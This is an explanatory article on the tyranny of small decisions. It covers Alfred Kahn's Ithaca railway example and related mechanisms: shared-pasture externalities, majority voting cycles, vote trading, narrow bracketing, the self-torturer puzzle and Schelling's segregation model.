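# The tyranny of small decisions and outcomes nobody chose

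## What is the tyranny of small decisions?

The tyranny of small decisions is a situation in which many small choices together produce a large outcome that nobody decided on. Each choice is sensible for the person who makes it, but the same people might have rejected the outcome if someone had asked them about it directly. The American economist Alfred E. Kahn (1917–2010) coined the phrase in a 1966 essay about markets, where customers buy one trip or one meal at a time while firms decide whether a whole service will exist. Other writers have since applied it to elections, health and, following the ecologist William Odum, the piecemeal loss of wetlands.

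### The railway at Ithaca

Kahn taught at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, and drew his example from the city. In the 1950s the Lehigh Valley Railroad's passenger trains were the only dependable way in and out of Ithaca, running in all weather and in both busy and slack weeks. They were also slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when conditions were good and went back to the train when conditions were bad. The fares from those remaining trips did not cover the cost of running the trains.

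Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, a short retelling of the story, dates the closure to May 1959. That month the railroad withdrew its flagship train, the Black Diamond, and cut its passenger service to four mainline trains, but passenger service at Ithaca station continued until February 1961. By then the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railways, had ruled that the company could end passenger service immediately. The company ran its trains for a few more days to give patrons time to readjust, according to an announcement by its president reprinted in Times News' *On this date*.

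Ithaca's travellers were dismayed by the closure, though their own ticket purchases had caused it. Kahn attributes this to a mismatch of scale, because each traveller decided about a single trip, while the railway had to add up thousands of those decisions and make one permanent, all-or-nothing decision. Kahn (1966), in *The tyranny of small decisions*, made the general point with a hundred consumers who each choose option x and so lead the market to supply a world of x. The same hundred might not have voted for that world. The trouble, he wrote, lies in "the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty", where "he" is the consumer, whom economics textbooks treat as king.

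Kahn (1988) later restated the argument in his textbook *The Economics of Regulation*, writing that every time someone picks x over y, the purchase is also "a vote for eliminating the possibility thereafter of choosing y". Buyers don't see it that way and have no reason to. Someone who takes the bus assumes the train will still be running next week, and one fare won't change whether it is. But if enough people reason this way, each of them correctly, the train service will end.

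### What would people have pledged?

Some services, such as stagecoaches, disappear without their loss being a mistake. To identify the losses that are mistakes, Kahn proposed a thought experiment in which each person in the towns along the line asks how much they would have committed every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If that sum is larger than what the person actually spent on fares, then "to that extent" the closure was a market failure, meaning that ordinary buying and selling left people worse off than they could have been. Kahn tried the experiment on himself and found that he would have pledged more than he had spent.

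To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose 1,000 travellers each make five trips a year on a passenger service at $10 a trip, so fares bring in $50,000 a year. The service has an avoidable cost of $100,000 a year, which is what the railway would save on crews, fuel, carriages and station staff by ending it. This leaves out track that freight trains need anyway. The railway loses $50,000 a year, so it ends the service.

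If each traveller would have pledged $120, the pledges would total $120,000, which is $20,000 more than the trains cost. Everybody could have paid $100, kept the train and come out $20 ahead. Closure destroys value in this case, but no traveller could have prevented it alone. Someone who doubled his trips out of loyalty would have spent another $50 and made several uncomfortable journeys to close one thousandth of the gap.

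If each traveller instead pledged $80, the pledge would still exceed the $50 they spent on fares, so the case would meet Kahn's condition. But the pledges would total $80,000, and the trains cost $100,000. Keeping the trains would cost $20,000 a year more than they are worth to their riders, so closing them may well be efficient even if everyone regrets it.

So Kahn's condition is too weak. His phrase "to that extent" is partly defensible, since the $30 difference between pledge and fares is real value missing from the railway's accounts, but a distorted signal can still lead to the right decision. Under a corrected test, closure was a failure of Kahn's kind if F < C < W, where F is total fares, C is the avoidable cost and W is the total that all the people affected would have pledged. These include people who never board, such as a shopkeeper whose customers arrive by rail. A full accounting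 would also add harms and savings to outsiders.

People might pledge more than they spend partly because a passenger in a blizzard would have paid well over $10 for that trip, and partly because they value having the train available on days when they don't use it. In 1964 the economist Burton Weisbrod called this second value option demand. People who are unsure whether they will ever visit a park or need a hospital will still pay something to keep it open, but an owner who charges only at the gate cannot collect that money. The Ithaca trains were a standby service that earned income only when people rode them. An honest pledge already includes option demand, so adding it separately counts it twice.

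### Can anyone trust a pledge?

Nobody at Ithaca had to pay what he said he would pay. Kahn had each person declare the sum only to himself, which removes any motive to bluff but also means nobody else can check it. Sums named aloud are not much more reliable, because a traveller who thinks the railway will count pledges but never collect them has a reason to name a high figure. The behaviour of airline passengers gives some reason to doubt such statements. According to Bailey's *Airline Deregulation* (1992), they talked as if they wanted better meals and wider seats but, given the choice, bought the cheaper ticket with fewer frills. The dismay of Ithaca's travellers is evidence that they valued the train, but it is weak evidence of whether they valued it at $80 or at $120.

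If the railway does collect, the bias is in the opposite direction. A traveller whose $120 is about a thousandth of the total can pledge nothing, hope that the other 999 pay, and ride anyway. This is the free-rider problem, and it affects any voluntary fund for something that non-contributors can also use. A rule that refunds everybody unless the total reaches $100,000 protects contributors from wasting their money, but travellers are still tempted to pledge nothing.

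A railway, however, can keep people off its trains. It could have sold a yearly pass for $100 and no other ticket. Each traveller who values the service at $120 would then gain by buying one, the cost would be covered, and nobody could ride without a pass. Kahn did something similar with telephones when he chaired New York's Public Service Commission in the 1970s. The cost of connecting a subscriber arises at installation and does not grow with use, so the commission moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year from call charges to the monthly lump sum, which subscribers paid even if they made no calls (Kahn, 1979, *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World*).

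That is a serious objection to the Ithaca story. If the pledges were real, an alert management could have turned them into revenue by selling passes, and a failure to sell passes is some evidence that they weren't. But passes can fail even when the pledges are real. If the railway goes on selling single tickets at $10, people will skip the pass and buy a ticket when it snows. A harder problem arises when travellers value the service differently. Suppose 400 of them value it at $210 a year and the other 600 at $60. The total is $120,000, the same as before and enough to justify the trains. But a pass priced at $210 would sell 400 copies and raise $84,000, while one priced at $60 would sell 1,000 and raise $60,000. No single price covers the $100,000 cost, so the railway would have to charge the two groups different prices, which requires being able to tell them apart.

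The Ithaca case is therefore better as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of a loss. Kahn's evidence for the size of the pledges was one man's introspection. The trains also faced competition from road and air travel, which federal money had helped to build up, and American railways' operating expenses rose by 7 percent between 1947 and 1957 while their passenger revenue fell. A line can close because its rivals are subsidised, or because its managers were slow to cut half-empty trains, without any tyranny of small decisions.

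### The author of the essay deregulates the airlines

Eleven years after the essay, President Jimmy Carter appointed Kahn to chair the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled American airlines' fares and routes since 1938. Under Kahn, the board opened routes to new carriers and let fares fall. In October 1978, Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act, which phased the board out. This looks like a change of heart, since Kahn had regretted the loss of an unprofitable train but now let airlines drop unprofitable routes.

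Kahn's own account does not support that reading. In his last interview, published by the Cato Institute, he said that he "didn't set out to deregulate" and had always been sceptical of the folklore of the free market. He had hesitated to take the job partly because he sympathised with the old practice of making busy routes subsidise thin ones. He also did not oppose subsidising thin routes openly. When Congress was determined to spend as much as $100 million a year on flights to small and isolated places, he granted that there was some case for it. He advised Congress to specify the services it wanted and buy them at the lowest cost, instead of covering the airlines' deficits as the existing system did. For a town in Ithaca's position, such a subsidy amounts to a pledge collected through taxes.

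Kahn's years at the board show how he weighed the failures of markets against those of regulation. *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917‐2010*, by Joskow and Noll, two economists who knew him, describes a man who assumed that markets were imperfect and came to think that attempts to correct them often made things worse. Small communities did lose flights and pay higher fares after 1978, even though the Act included a procedure for protecting their service. Kahn knew this and in 2004 still called deregulation "a nearly unqualified success", because fares had fallen for travellers as a whole. He was evidently willing to accept some losses like Ithaca's in exchange for those lower fares. Kahn's essay identifies a way for markets to go wrong, but he treated whether a regulator would do better as a separate question and answered it industry by industry.

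### Drift, stepwise reform and endorsement

Kahn also described a good example of a related idea, cumulative drift, which is slow change in one direction through steps that each look acceptable when people take them. His 1990 article *Deregulation* called the arrival of competition in the American telephone industry "essentially inadvertent". It began with a dispute over a clip-on muffler for telephone mouthpieces, continued with a 1959 ruling that let large companies build their own microwave links, and led to the antitrust settlement that broke up AT&T, the national telephone monopoly. Nobody planned this sequence, but each decision led naturally to the next, and all of them moved the industry towards competition. Drift takes time and has a direction, whereas Ithaca's travellers could in principle have ended their rail service through their choices in a single year.

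Kahn was pleased with where the telephone industry had drifted. Calling a change "drift" therefore doesn't imply that it was good or bad, and most people may welcome an outcome that nobody planned.

Stepwise reform changes policy in limited steps from the present state, each responding to a particular problem, without a plan for the end state. Its best-known defenders are the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom. It differs from moving slowly toward a fixed goal, which is what Kahn at first intended for the airlines. He gave up the gradual approach because a half-open market had its own problems. While a route licence was still worth something, airlines had reason to apply for more licences than they could use and to flood routes with flights to keep rivals out. The regulators of the telephone industry had no such goal, and their decisions come much closer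 to stepwise reform.

An endorsement test can be used to judge the outcome of any of these processes. It asks whether the people affected would have accepted the whole outcome if someone had offered it to them as one choice. The idea is already in the 1966 essay, in its example of the hundred consumers who never got to vote, but the test must also include the price of the alternative. If Ithaca's travellers were asked whether they would like to keep the train, all of them would say yes. If they were asked whether they would keep it for $100 a year each, those who value it at $120 would say yes, so closure fails the test, but those who value it at $80 would say no and so accept the closure, even though they regret it.

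The endorsement test and the corrected pledge test agree in both of those cases, but they can disagree. If the mixed group votes on the $100 charge, the 400 who value the train at $210 vote for it and the 600 who value it at $60 vote against. The majority has then endorsed closing a service worth $20,000 a year more than it costs. The tests disagree here because pledges reflect how much each person cares and can afford, while a vote counts every traveller equally.

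## How can steps that each look right end where nobody wants to be?

At least four mechanisms can lead people through sensible choices to an outcome that all of them would have rejected. In one, part of the harm from each choice falls on other people. In another, a group takes majority votes in an unlucky order. The other two need only one person, who either judges related decisions separately or takes steps whose individual effects are too small to notice. The four mechanisms rest on different assumptions, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

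### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose ten families graze cattle on a shared pasture, and each is deciding whether to add a cow. An extra cow earns its owner $100 a year but eats grass the other cattle would have eaten, which costs the village $200, or $20 per family. The owner gains $80, and the village as a whole loses $100. The table shows what one family gains or loses in a year.

| | No other family adds a cow | All nine others add a cow |
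| --- | --- | --- |
| This family adds a cow | +$80 | −$100 |
| This family does not | $0 | −$180 |

Adding the cow is worth $80 to the family in both columns, and in every case between them. So all ten families add one, and each ends up $100 poorer than if none had.

More generally, let g be the owner's gain, c the total cost of one cow and n the number of families who share that cost equally. A family adds a cow if g is greater than c/n, and the village loses if c is greater than g. Both conditions hold when g < c < ng. If the gain is $100 and there are ten families, this means any total cost between $100 and $1,000 per cow. With a thousand families the upper limit is $100,000, so a large group can do itself far more damage through choices that each benefit the family making them.

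The mechanism needs only a person who gets the whole gain from a choice and bears a fraction of the loss, as Ithaca's travellers did when they skipped the train. The families are not confused or short-sighted, and they may know exactly what the table shows.

Harm often occurs only when the number of contributions reaches a threshold, so people can object that their own contribution changed nothing. Kagan (2011) discusses such cases, in which the results are bad if enough people act but each person's act seems to make no difference. Suppose that on a larger common, nine extra cows do no damage and every tenth one destroys $2,000 worth of grazing. A family that doesn't know how many cows are already there has one chance in ten of adding the damaging one, so the expected cost of its cow is still $200. The objection holds only for a family that knows the count is far from the next threshold.

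### A majority at every step

A committee of three is choosing among four policies, x, a, b and y. The table gives each member's ranking, where 1 is the favourite.

| | x | a | b | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose three voters start with policy x. Voters 2 and 3 replace it with a, which voter 1 opposes. Voters 1 and 3 then replace a with b, and voters 1 and 2 replace b with y. Each voter has been on the winning side twice, yet all three prefer the original policy x to y.

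This happens because each vote moves the outcome up one place in the two winners' rankings and down three places in the loser's, from favourite to least favourite. Everyone wins twice and loses once, so everyone ends up with an outcome they rank one place lower than where they started.

The example also assumes that nobody can propose x again at the end, when it would win three to nil, and that the members vote for whichever of the two options they like better, without thinking ahead. If they all knew the rankings and the order of the votes, voter 3 would realise that b, his favourite, was going to lose to y in the last round, while a would beat y. He would vote for a in the second round, and a would be the final result. Voter 1 would hate that, but no other policy would suit all three better.

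McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that such cycles are close to the normal case once policies vary in two or more dimensions. He assumed that each member has an ideal policy and prefers whatever lies closer to it, that members vote sincerely on two options at a time, and that every policy would lose a majority vote to at least one other. Under those conditions, all policies belong to a single cycle, so a chair who picks the proposals can start from any policy and reach any other through a series of majority votes.

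A three-member council setting budgets for schools and roads shows how this can happen. Member A wants to spend $20 million on each. B wants $26 million for schools and $20 million for roads, and C wants $23 million for schools and $25.2 million for roads. On a chart with one axis for each budget, in millions of dollars, each member's ideal is 6 units from the other two. The present budget lies in the middle, 3.5 units from each ideal.

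Because A and B care only about distance, they are indifferent between the present budget and its mirror image across the line joining their ideals. If the chair proposes a budget a few thousand dollars closer to them than the mirror image, both vote yes. The chair then does the same with B and C, and then with A and C.

| | Schools ($m) | Roads ($m) | Distance from A's ideal | From B's | From C's |
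| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present budget | 23.0 | 21.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| After vote 1 (A and B in favour) | 23.0 | 18.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| After vote 2 (B and C in favour) | 29.0 | 21.7 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| After vote 3 (A and C in favour) | 17.0 | 28.7 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 6.9 |

After three votes, the council's budget is about twice as far from C's ideal as the old one was, and further still from A's and B's. The chair could keep moving the budget outwards indefinitely.

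McKelvey's last condition, that every policy loses to some other policy, fails if the council sets only one budget, because the amount that the middle member prefers beats every alternative. With two budgets, an unbeatable policy exists only if the members' ideals happen to balance around it, which is rare. The result does not require preferences based on distance. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) showed that agendas can still reach virtually any policy, including ones that everybody likes less than some alternative, as long as preferences are continuous and do not coincide locally for any two members.

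Real committees probably wander less than the council does. The council's chair can set any agenda, faces members who never look ahead, and needs some very large jumps. The last one moves the budget by almost 14 units, which is too much to call a small decision. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller measured how much a chair can influence the outcome using the yolk, their name for the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members' ideals in half. The smaller the yolk, the less a chair can do. They also found that it is much easier to move a series of votes towards the centre than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre.

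Legislators can get into the same trouble without a chair, by trading votes. In 1973 the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed that vote trades can each benefit both partners and together still leave every member worse off. Suppose each of three members sponsors two projects. A project brings its sponsor's district $3 million and costs each of the other two districts $2 million, so without trading, all six projects fail. Members 1 and 2 then agree to support one of each other's projects. Each gains $3 million and loses $2 million, a net gain of $1 million, while member 3 loses $4 million. Members 2 and 3 make the same deal, and so do members 1 and 3. Each member has now gained $1 million twice and lost $4 million once, for a net loss of $2 million.

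As in the pasture example, the traders leave part of the cost with someone else. A member who refuses on principle to trade loses the full $4 million when the other two strike their deal, so understanding the problem doesn't help him. The members' preferences also form a cycle, as the committee's did. Two members prefer the first trade to no projects, two want to add the second, two want to add the third, and all three prefer no projects to the result. Koehler proved in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975) that vote trading always requires the same pattern of preferences that produces majority cycles. Uslaner and Davis found in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1975) that the paradox can arise even under a stricter voting rule that requires unanimous consent for every bill.

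Trading isn't always harmful, and Riker and Brams thought the occasional trade probably does good. If each project brought its sponsor $5 million instead of $3 million, the same three deals would leave every member $2 million better off.

### One person, one decision at a time

A person can also reach a bad result with no neighbours and no opponents. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people two decisions on the same sheet of paper:

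- Choose between (A) a sure gain of $240 and (B) a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000.
- Choose between (C) a sure loss of $750 and (D) a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000.

Most people like a sure gain and will gamble to avoid a sure loss, so they choose A and D. Together, A and D give a 25 percent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. B and C together give a 25 percent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. The second combination is $10 better whether you win or lose, so no sensible attitude to risk can justify choosing A and D. In the original experiment, 73 percent of people chose A and D when the stakes were large and hypothetical, and 60 percent did when the stakes were small and real.

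Economists call this narrow bracketing, which means judging each decision without regard to the others. Someone who brackets broadly compares the combined results. Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), repeated the experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London, and surveyed a representative sample of Americans. Some participants saw two separate decisions, while others saw a single choice among the four combinations, with the combined results already calculated. In the laboratory sessions with real stakes, any losses came out of a £22 fee, which the experimenters had announced a day earlier so that participants would already think of it as theirs.

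| Setting | Stakes | Presentation | People | Chose A and D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | Small, real | Two decisions | 53 | 28% |
| Laboratory | Small, hypothetical | Two decisions | 44 | 34% |
| Laboratory | Large, hypothetical | Two decisions | 48 | 54% |
| Laboratory | Small, real | Combinations | 45 | 0% |
| US survey | Large, hypothetical | Two decisions | 88 | 66% |
| US survey | Large, hypothetical | Combinations | 86 | 6% |

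The error was less common than in 1981, but it almost vanished when people could see the combined results, which is good evidence that presenting the decisions separately caused it. However, in another of the survey's problems, 29 percent of people still chose the inferior combination when they saw all four side by side, even though it cost $50 on average. Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they have no good explanation for this.

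They estimated that people made about 89 percent of the survey decisions with narrow brackets. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same taste for risk, which is surely false, but a cruder check without that assumption supports the same conclusion. In two groups of respondents who faced the same options bundled differently, broad bracketing could account for at most 33 percent of the choices, whatever mixture of tastes people had. Education and skill at mathematics made little difference. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, checked whether each person's choices were consistent with any stable preference over the combined results, which avoided guessing at tastes. In three experiments, they rejected broad bracketing for 85 to 100 percent of their subjects.

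Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that the weakness shown by the paired gambles is general. Their proof uses the risk premium, which is the expected value a person will give up to avoid a gamble. B is worth $250 on average, so a person who takes the sure $240 gives up $10 to avoid it. D costs $750 on average, and the same person won't accept a sure loss of $750 to avoid it, so his premium for D is zero or less. But B is D with $1,000 added to every result. His premium therefore differs by at least $10 between two versions of one gamble, and $10 is the amount he loses. Any narrow bracketer whose premium changes when a fixed sum is added to all the payoffs can fall into a trap like this, and few economists believe that most people's premiums never change.

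The mechanism assumes that a person judges decisions separately and that his attitude to risk depends on the range of results he is considering. It can work even when all the harm falls on him. The experiments cover a few choices made within an hour, whereas the decisions that shape a career or a person's health may be years apart. Rabin and Weizsäcker expect judging decisions separately to do more harm in those cases, which is plausible, but their data can't show it.

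Broad bracketing can also make people more willing to take risks. Research cited in *Choice Bracketing* found that more people accept a gamble with equal chances of winning $2,000 and losing $500 if they can play it five times. They are right to treat the two offers differently, because a single play loses money half the time, while five plays lose money overall only if all five go badly, a 1 in 32 chance. The paper also describes cases in which narrow bracketing earned people more on average, so it isn't always a mistake in practice.

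### Steps too small to feel

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a person who has full information, foresees the whole sequence and still seems to have a good reason for every step towards disaster. Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006), call her Alice. She wears a device that passes a constant electric current through her body, controlled by a dial with settings from 0 to 1,000. After a period of trying out the settings freely, she may turn the dial up one notch each week, earning $10,000 each time. She can never turn it back, and the device stays on for the rest of her life.

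Quinn's puzzle has five premises:

1. Alice feels no difference between any two neighbouring settings.
2. She cares only about having more money and less pain.
3. At every setting, therefore, she prefers the next one.
4. At setting 1,000 she is in such agony that she would give back all $10 million to return to 0.
5. The preferences in premises 3 and 4 are both reasonable.

The standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers p to q and q to r must prefer p to r. Premise 3 then implies that Alice prefers setting 1,000 to setting 0, which contradicts premise 4. Quinn concluded that the theory needs revising. He thought Alice should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though she will want to go one notch further when she gets there.

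Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, deny premise 1. Suppose that during the trial period Alice visits each setting many times and describes how it feels. She might call the pain slight 96.3 percent of the time and moderate 3.7 percent of the time at one setting, and 96 and 4 percent at the next. She can't feel that difference on a single visit, but her records are evidence that the higher setting hurts more on average. Differences like this must exist somewhere along the dial, since the two ends feel so different. A rational Alice would weigh the extra expected pain against the $10,000 and stop once the pain outweighed the money.

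Voorhoeve and Binmore go further and argue that premise 1 contradicts the rest of the story. If setting 0 is painless and every setting feels exactly like the one before, then setting 1,000 is painless too. They compare Alice to a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. If the voltage rises slowly enough, most increases won't change the reading, but at some point it must go from 0 to 1. Similarly, Alice's poor ability to tell settings apart doesn't guarantee that she will miss every small change.

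This objection does not apply to a version of the puzzle in which Alice notices a slight increase in pain at each step and thinks every time that $10,000 is well worth it. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that she is using a shortcut. When two options look similar in one respect and different in another, people tend to ignore the respect in which they are similar. Alice therefore ignores pain at each of the thousand steps, and it decides her choice only when she compares the two ends of the dial. Tversky had produced cyclical preferences like these in real subjects, who usually thought they had made a mistake when he pointed out the cycle.

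So Voorhoeve and Binmore deny premise 5. They argue that Alice's step-by-step preferences are natural, but that she would give them up on reflection. They propose that she compare every setting with setting 0, taking the settings out of order so that no two similar ones follow each other. She might judge that moving from 0 to setting 11, with its $110,000, is as good as receiving $60,000 and staying at 0, and that she would pay $50,000 to avoid moving to setting 749, despite its $7.49 million. These comparisons give every setting a single dollar value, and preferences that follow those values cannot form a cycle.

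Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), accept Alice's preferences. They deny an unstated assumption in Quinn's list, that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. Their model is an author writing a book. He could skip any one hour of work and still finish, but if he skips every hour that he could skip, he will never finish. To be rational, he must work enough overall, and he may work even at moments when he would prefer to read the newspaper. Alice similarly has two projects, living more or less free of pain and making enough money. She must stop at a notch that satisfies both, but no exact notch is the correct one.

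Their best argument against the orthodox replies concerns smoking. Suppose each cigarette carries an independent risk of 1 in 100,000 of causing cancer. Someone who smokes 20 a day for 40 years has about a 95 percent chance of getting it, but the choice about the next cigarette looks the same every time. If each cigarette gives the same pleasure, a person with stable preferences can be rational under the standard theory only by always smoking or never smoking. Someone who smokes a few and then gives up counts as irrational, which seems harsh. The argument depends heavily on the assumption of equal pleasure, though. If the first cigarette of the week is the best, a rational person can smoke that one and refuse the rest.

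The orthodox side has a simple arithmetical argument. If pain and money can be put on one scale of value, and the thousand steps add up to a loss, then at least one step must be a loss. Tenenbaum and Raffman have to deny that Alice's aims fit on such a scale. They point out that if a man with chronic back pain received a one-off offer of $100,000 for an injection that made it imperceptibly worse, he would be foolish to refuse, however much pain he was already in. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), replies that their argument doesn't extend to most vague projects and fails even for Alice. White, in *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015), finds both the vague-project solution and the advice to make a plan and keep to it incomplete. That advice implies that Alice goes wrong if she plans to stop at 25 and stops at 26, but it is hard to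 say what she did wrong, since she likes 26 better and it is still quite bearable.

This dispute matters less for Alice than its length suggests, because everyone in it agrees that she should stop well before 1,000. They disagree about whether there is a right place to stop, and whether she could find it with better records.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to environmental damage. Most explanations of pollution rely on spillovers, in which people enjoy their own driving and leave most of the harm to others. Andreou argues that destruction doesn't require this conflict. A single person, or a community that acted with one mind and suffered all the consequences itself, could still ruin its surroundings through steps whose individual effects were negligible. University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) connects this to an example from the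 philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who imagines driving a gas-guzzling car just for fun. The drive is enjoyable and does no meaningful harm by itself. There may be good reasons to set a limit at roughly a certain point, but they are usually too vague to rule out one more small increase.

Andreou has shown that environmental ruin can occur without spillovers, but not that spillovers are unimportant. Actual drivers impose most of the harm they cause on others. If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right about Alice, the same reasoning applies, as they argue, to harm spread thinly over many people. An effect too small for anyone to notice can still make severe harm slightly more likely, and across a million people that increase may matter a good deal.

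### Which remedy works where?

The families on the pasture would benefit from a charge of $180 for each extra cow, equal to the damage it does to the other nine families. Adding a cow would then cost its owner $100 overall instead of earning him $80. A ban would work too, and all ten families would vote for it, since each would be $100 better off than without a rule. Somebody has to enforce either rule, because a family that breaks it alone still gains. Better information would not help, because the families already know how the year will end.

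A committee can protect itself by holding a final vote between the surviving proposal and the policy it started from. In the example, x would return by three votes to nil. The same safeguard would stop the six pet projects if the members had to vote on them as one package, because all three would reject it. But it wouldn't stop members 1 and 2 from passing just their own two projects at member 3's expense, because a majority prefers that outcome. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered letting members vote on one dimension at a time as a safeguard against a scheming chair. The council would then settle on $23 million for schools and $20 million for roads, the middle member's figure in each case, and the chair could not shift either. Member C would be 5.2 units from his ideal, which is worse for him than the original budget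 but better than the result of the chair's agenda.

Narrow bracketing has the simplest remedy of the four. When Rabin and Weizsäcker added up the combined outcomes for people, the share who chose the inferior combination fell from 28 percent to zero, without any charge, ban or new voting rule. But somebody has to know which decisions to consider together, and that is easier with two gambles on one sheet of paper than with ten years of spending.

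Doing the sums is less certain to save Alice, because she knows from the start what setting 1,000 feels like. If Arntzenius and McCarthy or Voorhoeve and Binmore are right, she needs to keep good records and compare each setting with setting 0 instead of last week's setting, and she can then tell roughly where to stop. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, no record will identify one setting as the place to stop, and a somewhat arbitrary limit does her little harm as long as it falls in the bearable range. On either view, being able to turn the dial back would help her most, because she could then correct an overshoot.

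Many practical problems involve more than one mechanism. Most of the harm from a driver's exhaust falls on other people, and he can't perceive the effect of a single trip. With accurate measurements, he would know what the trip does, but he would still have a reason to take it. A fuel tax would discourage the trip, but whoever sets the tax needs those measurements to choose the rate.

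## When is an outcome nobody chose a bad one?

People who complain about an outcome nobody chose may mean that nobody intended it, that nobody foresaw it, or that the people affected would have rejected it. Only the last is a complaint about the outcome itself, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Nobody planned competition in the American telephone industry, yet Kahn welcomed it. The families on the pasture knew what their extra cows would do and still reached a result that all ten families would have voted against. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about "unanticipated" consequences, but social scientists have largely replaced his word with "unintended", which makes it easy to overlook cases like the pasture.

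### Orders that nobody designed

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". For example, the first man to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not know he was laying the foundation of civil law.

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) built much of his social theory on this idea, which he called spontaneous order. His best-known example is the price system. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. No planner could have told each of them how much to save, because the knowledge of who can do without tin is scattered among them. Hayek thought that language and law had grown in a similar way, as speakers adjusted to each other and judges settled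 one dispute at a time. In *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967), he blamed the ancient Greeks for the misleading habit of dividing everything into the natural and the artificial, which leaves no place for things that people create without designing them.

Hayek gave a good reason to expect that an undesigned order will sometimes use more knowledge than any designer has. The reason is strongest where people face the consequences of their own mistakes and can try something else, as a speaker does by rephrasing when nobody understands. Ithaca's travellers got no such feedback before their trains stopped running. Hayek himself accepted that judge-made law can develop badly and need legislation to correct it.

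Ferguson's examples also include a bad outcome. The first man to follow a leader did not realise that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which the greedy would later use to seize his possessions. *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1971), lists typewriter keyboards, systems of coinage and the pitches of screws as things that can survive despite being inefficient until somebody makes a heroic effort to change them. So the fact that nobody designed an outcome is not evidence that it is good or bad.

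### Seventy people in a line

Schelling's main subject was how far a collective result can differ from what individuals want. He placed 70 people of two kinds, stars and zeros, at random along a line. Each person counts the four nearest people on each side as neighbours and wants at least half of them to be of his own kind. Anyone who is dissatisfied moves to the nearest spot where half his neighbours would be of his kind, squeezing in between two others. The dissatisfied people take turns from left to right, without trying to predict what the others will do.

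The line began 0 + 0 0 0 + + 0 + 0 0 +, where each + is a star. Only one of the five neighbours of the star in second place is a star (people near the ends have fewer than eight neighbours). He moves right past six people to a spot where four of his eight neighbours are stars. A move like this tends to make the new spot more attractive to other stars and less attractive to zeros, so some people who were content become discontented and move too.

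At the start, 26 of the 70 people were discontented. After two rounds nobody was, and the line consisted of six solid blocks averaging about 12 people each. People who had wanted at least 50 percent of their neighbours to be their own kind got 81.5 percent on average, and 30 of the 70 had no neighbour of the other kind at all. A line of alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone. When Schelling repeated the exercise on a checkerboard, people separated only slightly if they wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, but strikingly if they wanted half.

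These 70 people would have no complaint about their outcome, although Schelling's model is famous for showing that individual choices can produce results nobody wants. They don't mind mixing or separation, as long as they aren't outnumbered. Compared with the random line, 26 of them are better off and nobody is worse off. Pancs and Vriend (2003), in *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, likewise point out that with these preferences, a completely segregated city may be just as good for its residents as an integrated one.

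The result is different if people actively like mixing. *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world* (Zhang, 2004) models people who all like a half-black, half-white neighbourhood best, but would rather be in the majority than in the minority. Two people swap homes if they jointly gain from it. Suppose, using invented scores, that a person with eight neighbours scores 100 when four are of his own colour, and loses 10 points for each one above four and 25 for each one below. A white resident and a black resident who each have three neighbours of their own colour score 75 each. If they swap homes, each has five and scores 90.

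The pair gains 30 points, but both places are now further from an even mix. If the neighbours see the same mix as the movers did, five people in each place lose 10 points and three lose 25, for a total loss of 125 points in each place and 250 in all. As on the pasture, the movers get the whole gain while most of the loss falls on others. Zhang proved that if people rarely act against these preferences, the city is segregated almost all the time in the long run, whatever pattern it starts with. A stronger liking for even mixes doesn't prevent this, as long as people would rather live entirely among their own colour than entirely among the other. Zhang's residents, unlike Schelling's, have good reason to reject the outcome.

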